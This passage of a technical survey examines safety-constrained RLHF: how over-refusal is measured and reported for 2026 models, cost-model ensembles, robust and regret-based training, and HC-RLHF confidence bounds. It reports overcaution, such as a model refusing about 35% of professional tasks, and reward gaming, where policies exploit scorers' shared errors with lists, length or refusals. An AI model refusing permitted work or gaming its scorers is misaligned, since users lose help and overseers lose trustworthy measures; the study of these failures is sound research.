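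Cui and colleagues judged responses on the full set by searching for typical refusal phrases, and used GPT-4 on the smaller sets. In samples from two models, the two methods' results differed by only 1.2% and 2.4%. These figures don't measure how many answers lack substance. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 as the judge, with a prompt that describes every request as benign and asks whether the response is an "unwarranted denial". That wording makes the judge less likely to question whether a request was mislabeled as benign, and the judge could fail to count a bland answer as a refusal.

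Later datasets extend the same idea. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input and finds over-refusal rates of 48.80% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.40% for MiMo-V2-Omni. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) expands the types of resemblance to 18, adding satire and harmless jargon from other cultures. Its prompts are for training, and it keeps only those that the target model has already answered properly. This filter would make a test set useless for measuring over-refusal, because it removes the prompts that the model over-refuses.

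### Rates in 2026

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% across 21 recent models, using OR-Bench prompts and a Llama-70B judge. Over-refusal was almost uncorrelated with harmful compliance ($r = -0.032$). However, Cui and colleagues had found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones across 32 older models.

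The newer result suggests that some developers have reduced one error without increasing the other. It does not show that a given model can be made more cautious without over-refusing more, because the 21 models also differ in size, data and training method. Changes within one model family can still show a trade-off. Anthropic reports that, on tests of cybersecurity coding, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

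Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports both kinds of error for several models. Its tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table below shows rates of harmful responses, calculated from the card's rates of harmless ones. "API" means the model without a system prompt, and claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer service, whose system prompt includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful responses, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmful responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
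|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

On claude.ai, every model gave fewer harmful responses and refused more benign requests. Each row therefore shows one set of model weights at two operating points. Over-refusal increased only slightly, but Anthropic's benign prompts are probably much easier than OR-Bench's, so rates from the two tests aren't comparable.

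The table also leaves out the safeguards that Anthropic runs around its models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that queries on some topics go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that counted refusals as failures and one that included the older model's answers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms.

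Fable 5's over-refusal rate of 0.01% is compatible with all of this because it describes the model without those safeguards. That rate is the relevant one for a study of training methods, but a user who wants help with a biology task experiences the combined rate of the model and its safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra added fewer excessive or judgemental caveats, which a count of refusals would miss. OpenAI built its harmful-request benchmark from cases that earlier models handled poorly, so the benchmark's error rates don't describe ordinary use.

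### How helpfulness scores hide refusals

Studies of constrained RLHF often report average reward or a helpfulness win rate instead of counting refusals, and an average can easily hide them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test prompts are benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a more cautious policy refuses ten of these, losing 2 points of reward each time. The average falls by 0.02. If the policy's other answers score 0.03 higher because they are slightly longer or more polished, the average rises even though the policy refuses a fifth of the benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

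Win rates on red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful answers, have a different problem. A good response to many of these prompts is a refusal, and a judge asked about helpfulness may prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer. Wachi and colleagues noticed this in early experiments with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 rated both a model trained only for safety and the second-round *Safe RLHF* model as more helpful than the researchers did.

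According to Wachi and colleagues, Dai and colleagues measured both helpfulness and safety on the same red-team prompts in *Safe RLHF*. The large helpfulness gain reported there for Beaver-v3 may therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats benign requests. Wachi and colleagues instead measured helpfulness on 129 benign prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and safety on 83 red-team prompts from *Safe RLHF*.

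Separate prompts fix the judge's confusion but may still miss over-refusal, because ordinary instructions rarely resemble harmful ones. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a model with either of two defences against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around safety training) refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions on average. The same defences raised its refusal rate on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points.

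### What a study needs to report

A reader can judge the trade-off made by a pessimistic method only if the study reports at least the following:

- The rate of unsafe compliance on harmful requests and the rate of over-refusal on benign look-alikes, for the same model with the same system prompt and safeguards, and for a baseline without the added caution.
- The quality of answers to ordinary benign requests, which reveals bland answers that a count of refusals misses.
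- The number of prompts in each set, the source of their labels, and the rule for judging partial refusals and safe completions.
- Results at several levels of caution for both the method and the baseline. With one level each, a method that refuses more and complies with fewer harmful requests may be no better than the baseline with a stricter limit.

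## Ensembles of cost models

A method that adds $k$ times an uncertainty to each estimated cost must measure that uncertainty. The usual approach is to train several cost models, called an *ensemble*, and check how much their scores for the same response differ. The models have the same task but differ in some random detail of training, so their scores should differ most where data are scarce.

Ensembles are therefore suited to errors that come from scarce data, but not to mistakes that labellers make consistently, because every member learns those.

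### Training the members

Most research on ensembles in RLHF concerns reward models, but cost models have the same architecture, so developers can build ensembles of them in the same ways. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, lists most of the options below.

| Method | What differs between members | Scoring a response with five members |
|---|---|---|
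| Full copies, different seeds | Starting values of the scoring layer, order of the examples | Five full passes |
| Full copies, resampled data | Also the examples each member sees | Five full passes |
| Adapters | A small set of added weights | Five passes, one stored base model |
| Several heads | Only the last layers | About one pass |
| Dropout | Random parts of one model, switched off anew at each pass | Five passes, one stored model |
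| Different pretrained bases | Everything, including what the base model learned from raw text | Five full passes, after five pretraining runs |

Resampling makes the members more diverse but less accurate, because each one sees fewer distinct examples. For this reason, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) trained every member on all the data and varied only the random seed.

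Running full copies takes a lot of memory and compute. Five cost models of 7 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, need 70 GB of memory instead of 14 GB for one, and all five must score every response during training. Coste and colleagues call ensembles relatively inexpensive, but only in comparison with pretraining a larger reward model.

Sharing most of the network among ensemble members reduces the computing resources needed. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model gave about the same result as three separate models. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) uses adapters instead of separate heads, and notes that even full copies of the reward model may lack diversity.

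Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, consider ensembles too computationally demanding for online training. They instead use a single reward model that outputs a range of plausible scores, and they give responses with a wide range less influence on the policy. They calibrate the ranges on held-out data similar to the training data, so the calibration guarantee may fail once the policy writes a different kind of response.

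*RewardUQ* found that model size and initialization had the largest effect on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Many earlier studies started from a general language model and would probably have done better with one already tuned as a reward model. *RewardUQ* measured accuracy and calibration but did not train any policies.

### Combining the scores

Suppose $M$ cost models give a response the costs $C_1, \dots, C_M$. Their average and spread (the standard deviation) are

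$$\bar C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(C_i-\bar C)^2}.$$

A developer can use the average of the scores ($\bar C$), the average plus $k$ spreads ($\bar C + ks$), or the highest score. For example, five members might give the disguised harmful answer about cleaning products costs of $-1.5$, $-1.1$, $-0.7$, $-0.3$ and $+1.1$. The average is $-0.5$ and the spread is 1.0. With a limit of zero, the answer passes if the developer uses the average, although one member's score marks it as clearly harmful. The average plus one spread is $+0.5$ and the highest score is $+1.1$, so either rule blocks it.

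For a reward model, the dangerous error is an overestimate, so a cautious reward ensemble subtracts the spread or takes the lowest score, the opposite of what a cautious cost ensemble does. A developer who reused the reward code for costs without reversing it would make responses look safer the more the models disagreed about them.

Taking the highest score avoids choosing $k$, but the number of members then sets the level of caution. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. Adding members therefore makes this rule stricter, even if the new members are no more accurate.

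In constrained RLHF, the pessimistic cost replaces the ordinary one in the combined score:

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\big(\bar C(x,y) + k\,s(x,y)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ then has to be updated using the average pessimistic cost. Updating it with the average of $\bar C$ would enforce the original limit, and the spread would only affect which responses the policy favours. Even with the right update, the penalty for disagreement between the cost models is $\lambda k s$, which almost disappears when the policy is comfortably within the limit and $\lambda$ falls towards zero.

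The result also depends on whether scores are averaged over responses before or after taking the highest score across models. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and two cost models score them $(+2, -3)$ and $(-3, +2)$. Each model's average is $-0.5$, so the policy meets the limit under both. Taking the higher score for each response first gives an average of $+2$, which is well over the limit. A developer who wants the policy's average cost to be acceptable under every model needs a separate limit for each model, which is a weaker requirement than a limit on the average of the highest scores.

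### How much the spread can separate

The table continues the cleaning-products example with invented spreads. For the sound answers, these spreads are smaller than the uncertainties in the earlier table, which makes this case more favourable to pessimism.

| Response | Average cost | Spread | Pessimistic cost, $k=0.7$ | Pessimistic cost, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer, familiar field | −1 | 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.7 |
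| Sound answer, unfamiliar field | −1 | 1.2 | −0.16 | +0.2 |
| Disguised harmful answer | −0.5 | 1.0 | +0.20 | +0.5 |
| Disguised harmful answer, shared blind spot | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.43 | −0.4 |

With $k=1$ and a limit of zero for each response, the ensemble blocks the harmful answer in the third row, but it also blocks the sound answer in the unfamiliar field. The harmful answer passes until $k$ reaches 0.5 and the sound one until $k$ reaches 0.83, so only values between these separate the two answers. Coste and colleagues penalise the variance, $s^2$, instead of the spread, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.69 because squaring increases the larger spread more.

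Five members also give a poor estimate of the spread. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in the estimated variance at about 71%. With $k=0.7$, a five-member ensemble would fail to block the harmful answer 27% of the time because its estimated spread was too small, and it would block the unfamiliar sound answer 23% of the time. The 27% and 23% figures assume that the spreads in the table are the true ones, the scores are normally distributed and the averages are exact. The policy trains against one particular ensemble, so it can move towards the harmful answers whose spread that ensemble underestimates.

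A limit on average cost makes the separation even harder. Suppose the refusal has a reward of 0, a cost of $-2$ and a spread of 0.1, and the policy gives the response with the highest combined score. With $k=0.7$, the policy gives the harmful answer until $\lambda$ reaches about 1.9, but it refuses the question in the unfamiliar field once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.1. No value of $k$ reverses this order in the example, so any single multiplier large enough to stop the harmful answer also causes the over-refusal.

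### Errors that all members share

In the last row of the table, all members make nearly the same mistake, so the spread is only 0.1. The harmful answer passes unless $k$ exceeds 5, and a $k$ that large blocks even the sound answer in the familiar field, which fails at about $k=3.3$.

A simple model shows what an ensemble can detect. Write each member's score as

$$C_i = c^* + b + e_i,$$

where $c^*$ is the true cost, $b$ is an error common to all members, and the $e_i$ are independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $M$ members reduces the independent part to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The spread estimates $\sigma$ and contains no information about $b$. With many members, $\bar C + ks$ approaches $c^* + b + k\sigma$, which is at least the true cost only if $k\sigma \ge -b$.

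*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies trained on reward ensembles. Adding members brings the policy closer to the one that the true reward would produce, provided the members' errors average out. If the members share a bias, the policy instead converges to the one that their biased average would produce.

The ensemble members share most of their error even on the disguised harmful answer that the ensemble blocks. The answer's true cost is $+3$ and its average estimate is $-0.5$, a gap of 3.5 times the ensemble's spread. With $k=1$, its pessimistic cost is $+0.5$, which exceeds the limit if the limit applies to each response, but is well below the true cost. If the limit applies to the average, a single sound answer with a pessimistic cost of $-0.7$ would offset this one.

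### Experiments with reward ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles using the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses, and in one version of the data they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among annotators. They trained five small reward models on the labels and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them.

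One optimisation method was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The largest $n$ was 12,500. Compared with a typical single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the average score eventually lowered the gold reward, but selecting by the lowest score, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance, did not.

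The researchers also used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. There, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which made the final policy noticeably worse. Ensembles of four and five performed about equally well, and usually better than ensembles of three.

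Without a penalty on disagreement between ensemble members, the policy moved towards responses they disagreed about. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only by about 20% when training penalised the variance.

These results may be too favourable, because randomly flipped labels contain no consistent mistake for every ensemble member to learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. For each task and size, the 25 resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data, but models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

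The pretraining run mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. On a summarisation task, responses chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling beat those of the starting policy at the rates below, according to a larger reward model.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

The ensembles in the table used the plain average, which was usually the best rule or close to it. Taking the lowest score was generally worse than the other rules.

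Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five members shared. After training for helpfulness, about 50% of the policy's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member scored these changes higher, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for responses unlike any in the training data. Strong optimisation makes a policy produce more such responses.

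A third task in the study is the closest to harm scoring. The ensemble members learned from individual summaries labeled as factually consistent with their source or not, much as a cost model learns from safe/unsafe labels. Ensembles helped only a little, and using members from different pretraining runs made little difference. All the policies learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. A policy trained against cost models could similarly learn to refuse, and every ensemble member would probably score the refusals as safe.

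### Variance-aware training and a common formula

Banerjee and colleagues use the spread to hold the policy in place instead of lowering the score of disputed responses. Their training objective for a response is

$$\hat R(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\hat R$ is the average reward and $\sigma^2$ the variance between reward models. This is the usual KL penalty with a separate weight for each response, so the policy moves least where the reward models disagree most. In their three-option simulation, this cut the share of runs that did worse than choosing at random from 39% to 0.15%.

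They then trained 80 policies with this variance-aware objective and 80 with ordinary PPO for each combination of language model and scorer. One combination used the small model GPT-2 with ten reward models, and the others used language models prompted to give a range of scores. The variance-aware policies had more consistent rewards. Their main benefit is a lower risk of doing worse than the reference policy, but ordinary PPO can still get higher rewards when the reward estimates are accurate. The theory assumes that errors are independent and average to zero, so it doesn't cover errors that the reward models share.

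If this approach were applied to harm, it would affect over-refusal differently from adding the spread to the cost. A disputed answer would stay about as likely as under the reference policy. If the reference policy already answers questions in an unfamiliar field, the trained policy would mostly continue to answer them. But it would also continue to give any disputed harmful answers that the reference policy gives.

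Hahami and colleagues derive the common ways of combining reward scores from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse but pays a price for moving it away from the ensemble's distribution. For costs, the corresponding estimate is

$$\tilde C = \tau \ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{C_i/\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the adversary's price. As $\tau$ grows, $\tilde C$ approaches the average, and as $\tau$ falls towards zero, it approaches the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average plus $\sigma^2/(2\tau)$, which is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues use.

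The approximation can become too cautious. For the five costs listed earlier, the table compares the exact formula with the variance penalty.

| Adversary's price $\tau$ | Exact estimate | Average plus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.46 | −0.45 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | +0.70 | +1.50 |

At $\tau = 0.25$, the variance penalty gives a cost above $+1.1$, the highest estimate from any of the five members. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the members can justify such an estimate.

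For simplicity, the method sets the adversary's penalty coefficient equal to the KL coefficient $\beta$, so developers have one less setting to tune. In constrained RLHF, applying the formula to the combined score $r - \lambda C$ then gives a pessimistic cost of $\bar C + \lambda\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Raising the multiplier $\lambda$ therefore increases both the weight on cost and the added caution, which could push a policy towards refusal faster than either change alone.

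### Worst-case sets and regret

An ensemble is a short list of plausible scorers. *Robust* methods replace the list with a continuous set, such as every reward function within a certain distance of the learned one, and train the policy for the worst case in the set. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) uses a small ensemble of reward models with different seeds as the set. It optimises a mixture of ordinary and worst-case reward, because optimising the worst case alone reduces ordinary performance too much.

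"Robust" can also refer to changes in the prompts. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train for the worst mix of prompts near the training data. This protects against a shift in what users ask, but the learned reward model scores responses as before during policy training.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why plain worst-case training can overshoot. Suppose an adversary can change the estimated rewards $\hat r_i$ of the responses to a prompt by a total of $\delta$. If the policy gives response $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, its worst-case reward is

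$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

The penalty depends only on the probability of the most likely response, so it encourages the policy to spread probability over several responses, whatever their quality. Wang and colleagues propose minimising worst-case *regret* instead. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best policy's reward, both measured under the adversary's rewards.

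For example, take three harmless answers with estimated rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and let $\delta = 2$.

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First 75%, second 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| First 50%, second 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Maximising worst-case reward leads to the even split, while minimising regret leads to giving the first answer 75% of the time. If the estimates are correct, the average reward is 2.75 for the regret-based policy and 2.5 for the even split. Wang and colleagues prove that regret-based training does at least as well as plain worst-case training whenever the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, even if its scores are otherwise wrong.

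The experiments compared the methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, with a small reward model for training and a larger one for evaluation. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. Each method's result is its highest improvement over the starting policy at any point in training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak held-out reward |
|---|---|
| Regret-based training | 1.43 |
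| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 |
| Plain worst-case training | 0.79 |

Both ensembles did worse than ordinary PPO, unlike in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. One difference is that they measured reward at the end of training rather than at its peak. An ensemble's main benefit may be to prevent reward from declining after the peak, which a comparison of peaks does not show. In practice, developers also lack a trusted evaluator for detecting when the peak has passed.

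However, regret is a poor substitute for caution about harm. A cost limit concerns the level of harm, and a policy can have low regret while its true cost is over the limit. The proof also relies on a correct ranking, but the disguised harmful answer in the cleaning-products example is dangerous because the scorer ranks it too favourably. The regret-based algorithm would even add a bonus to that answer, as it does to any response with a high estimated reward but a low probability.

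Plain worst-case training suits a cost limit better, but the choice of set matters. With the set used by Wang and colleagues, the worst-case average cost is $\sum_i \pi_i C_i + \delta \max_i \pi_i$. The second term penalizes a policy that always gives the same refusal as much as one that always gives the same harmful answer. This set treats the cost model as equally unreliable everywhere, whereas an ensemble at least indicates where some of its scores are less reliable.

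### From rewards to costs

Cost ensembles have a technical advantage over reward ensembles because the safe/unsafe labels in *Safe RLHF* already give every cost model roughly the same zero. Comparisons alone don't determine a reward model's zero, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training loss to make the lowest score across ensemble members meaningful. The safety labels don't guarantee a common scale, though, so a member that gives more extreme scores could dominate both the spread and the highest score.

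The gains reported for reward ensembles are harder to transfer to cost models. The reward experiments measured overall quality, and a method can raise average quality without blocking the rare harmful answers that matter for a safety limit. The experiments also didn't count refusals of benign requests in unfamiliar fields, where the running example suggests a cost ensemble would do the most damage.

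As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a cost-model ensemble in constrained RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains under a pessimistic cost constraint but uses a single cost model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes three successors to *Safe RLHF* without mentioning an ensemble for any of them. Pan and colleagues include PKU-SafeRLHF among their datasets, but they measure uncertainty about reward and set no cost limit.

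*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* is mathematically close to pessimistic cost estimation because it rewrites constrained training as a worst-case problem. But the worst case is over the multiplier, not the cost model's errors. Its language-model experiment tracked whether training converged on a 70-million-parameter model, so it doesn't show whether the policy became safer.

A direct test would compare a policy trained with the ensemble to one trained with a single cost model and a stricter cost limit. If both policies refused the same number of benign requests, any difference in how often they complied with harmful ones would show whether disagreement among the ensemble's members helps identify harmful answers.

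## Upper confidence bounds on average cost

The spread of an ensemble indicates how uncertain the cost model's score for a single response is. A developer can instead accept the scores and allow only for sampling uncertainty, which arises because training and testing cover a limited number of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), does this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method has a proven upper limit on how often it returns a policy whose average cost is too high. This average uses the cost model's scores, so the proof doesn't cover harm that the cost model underestimates.

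### The Seldonian framework

HC-RLHF follows the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm must then satisfy

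$$\Pr\big(g(\text{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the data and $\text{alg}(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns. It may return "no solution found", which counts as acceptable. The guarantee is only probabilistic because, as Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues explained in a 2017 preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, it is generally impossible to guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur.

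Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on insulin dosing for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The simulator supplied the patient's blood sugar directly, so the guarantee applied to the harm itself. HC-RLHF has no direct measurement of harm and uses the average score from a learned cost model as $g$.

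### How HC-RLHF works

The method has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set. Training never uses the safety set.
2. Train the policy to maximise reward under a pessimistic limit on average cost.
3. Have the trained policy answer the safety prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. Return the policy if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return no solution.

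The pessimistic limit in training is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C]$ is the average cost of sampled responses, $\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C]$ is their standard deviation, and $\tau$ is the limit, normally zero. The safety test uses Student's t-test, a standard method for bounding an average. With $m$ safety prompts, an average cost of $\bar C$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the policy passes if

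$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau.$$

The factor $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ depends on the confidence level and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample.

A policy that only just meets the limit in training would often fail the test, so $K$ adds a margin:

$$K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}.$$

Here $B$ is the batch size of a training update and $n_s$ is the number of safety prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues chose the coefficients 4 and 2 by experiment. The 2 probably comes from an older recipe in UMass Amherst's tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, which doubles the test's margin during training because training tends to select a policy that looks safer on the training data than it is. The tutorial calls this doubling "a hack", and its companion page, *Advanced Topics*, lists finding a more principled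 replacement as an open problem.

The guarantee doesn't depend on $K$; a larger $K$ only makes the policy more likely to pass. UMass Amherst explains that any way of choosing the policy is valid as long as it doesn't use the safety data, so a developer could put an ordinary *Safe RLHF* policy through the same test and get the same guarantee. But the test could only accept or reject that policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that a third party has already trained.

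### The size of the margins

Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 8 and the developer wants 90% confidence. With 4,000 safety prompts, the test's margin is

$$1.28 \times \frac{8}{\sqrt{4000}} \approx 0.16.$$

With a batch of 64, $K$ is about 0.69 and the training margin is

$$4 \times 1.295 \times \frac{8}{\sqrt{64}} + 2 \times 0.16 \approx 5.5.$$

The training margin is therefore 34 times the test's margin, and the batch term accounts for 94% of the training margin. The older recipe only doubles the test's margin, which would give 0.32.

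In the experiments, each of four GPUs sampled two responses to each of 16 prompts per update, for a total of 64 prompts and 128 responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues don't specify which count they used as $B$. The training margin would be 4.0 if $B$ were 128, and 7.7 if $B$ were 32, the number of responses on a single GPU.

These margins are all much larger than sampling error requires. The training code estimated the average and standard deviation from the 256 most recent costs on each GPU, or 1,024 in total. For that many independent costs, an ordinary 90% margin is 0.32. The costs come in pairs from the same prompt, and some come from slightly older versions of the policy, so the real error would be somewhat larger, but not by enough to explain a margin of 4 or more.

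In practice, then, the training margin mostly penalises variation in cost between responses. Unlike an ensemble's spread, $\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C]$ measures how much a single cost model's estimates vary from one response to another. A policy that always gives the disguised harmful answer about cleaning products gets an estimated cost of $-0.5$ every time. The standard deviation of its costs is zero, so the policy meets the pessimistic limit however large $K$ is.

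By contrast, suppose that nine in ten responses have a cost of $-2$ and the tenth has a cost of $+6$. The average is $-1.2$ and the standard deviation is 2.4, so with $K = 0.69$ the pessimistic cost is about $+0.5$, which is over the limit. The margin can therefore discourage occasional very harmful responses if the cost model gives them high costs, though limits on the worst responses do so more directly.

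### The extra term in the policy gradient

The standard deviation belongs to the whole set of responses, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. The policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters, converts one into the other. Write $\mu = \mathbb{E}[C]$ and $S = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[C^2] - \mu^2}$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla S = \frac{\nabla \mathbb{E}[C^2] - 2\mu\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[C]}{2S}.$$

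For any fixed score $f$ of a response, $\nabla\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[f\,\nabla\log\pi]$. Applying this identity to $C^2$ and to $C$ gives

$$\nabla S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C^2 - 2\mu C}{2S}\,\nabla\log\pi\right].$$

Each response is therefore trained on the score

$$\tilde r - \lambda C - \lambda K\,\frac{C^2 - 2\mu C}{2S},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward minus the KL penalty and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. In the closing formula of the paper's derivation, the denominator appears to be the mean $\mu$ instead of the standard deviation $S$. The line before it has $S$, so this is probably a misprint. Code that followed the printed formula would behave very differently. Once the average cost fell below zero, the extra term would change sign and reward variation.

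Completing the square gives $C^2 - 2\mu C = (C-\mu)^2 - \mu^2$, which makes the term easier to interpret. The $\mu^2$ is the same for every response, so it has no effect on the average gradient. The remaining penalty, $\lambda K (C-\mu)^2/(2S)$, grows as a response's cost moves away from the average in *either* direction. The table shows the effect for $\mu = -6$, $S = 8$, $K = 0.69$ and $\lambda = 1$.

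| Estimated cost | Penalty for distance from average | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −22 | 11.0 | −11.0 |
| −14 | 2.8 | −11.2 |
| −6 | 0 | −6.0 |
| +2 | 2.8 | +4.8 |
| +10 | 11.0 | +21.0 |

Raising a response's cost from $+2$ to $+10$ adds about 16 to its penalty, twice as much as without the extra term. A response with a cost of $-22$ scores slightly worse than one with a cost of $-14$, although the cost model rates the first as safer.

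Using an upper confidence bound could increase or reduce over-refusal. If the costs of real answers vary widely and refusals all have about the same cost, refusing more often reduces the variation. But if refusals have much lower costs than typical answers, costs vary more under a policy that mixes the two than under one that always answers. A larger margin also makes the limit stricter, which raises the multiplier $\lambda$ and so favours refusals.

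### What the theorem assumes

By the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a policy with average cost over the limit is at most $\delta$. This holds because the algorithm fails only if the policy's average cost is over the limit while the test's upper bound is within it. The upper bound is then below the average cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

With $\delta = 0.1$, at most 10% of runs return a policy over the limit, but the share of returned policies that are over the limit can be much higher. Suppose 100 developers run the method, and training gives 90 of them a policy just over the limit and 10 a policy well within it. About nine of the 90 policies over the limit pass the test by luck, and all 10 of the others pass. Nine of the 19 returned policies, or 47%, are then over the limit.

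The theorem requires the test costs to be independent of one another and of the training. If a policy fails the test and the developer adjusts the training and retests on the same prompts, the costs are no longer independent of the training. UMass Amherst specifies that each new attempt needs entirely new safety data. Even then, the guarantee applies to each attempt separately. If ten successive policies are all just over the limit and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

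The t-test also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. For 4,000 costs this is usually a good approximation, unless a few extreme costs dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian", and UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* uses that name for its t-test algorithm. By this definition, HC-RLHF with the t-test is quasi-Seldonian too. An appendix to the HC-RLHF paper gives Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It doesn't assume normality, but it requires every cost to lie in a known range. If that range is 80 points wide, the margin for 4,000 prompts is 1.36, compared with 0.16 for the t-test.

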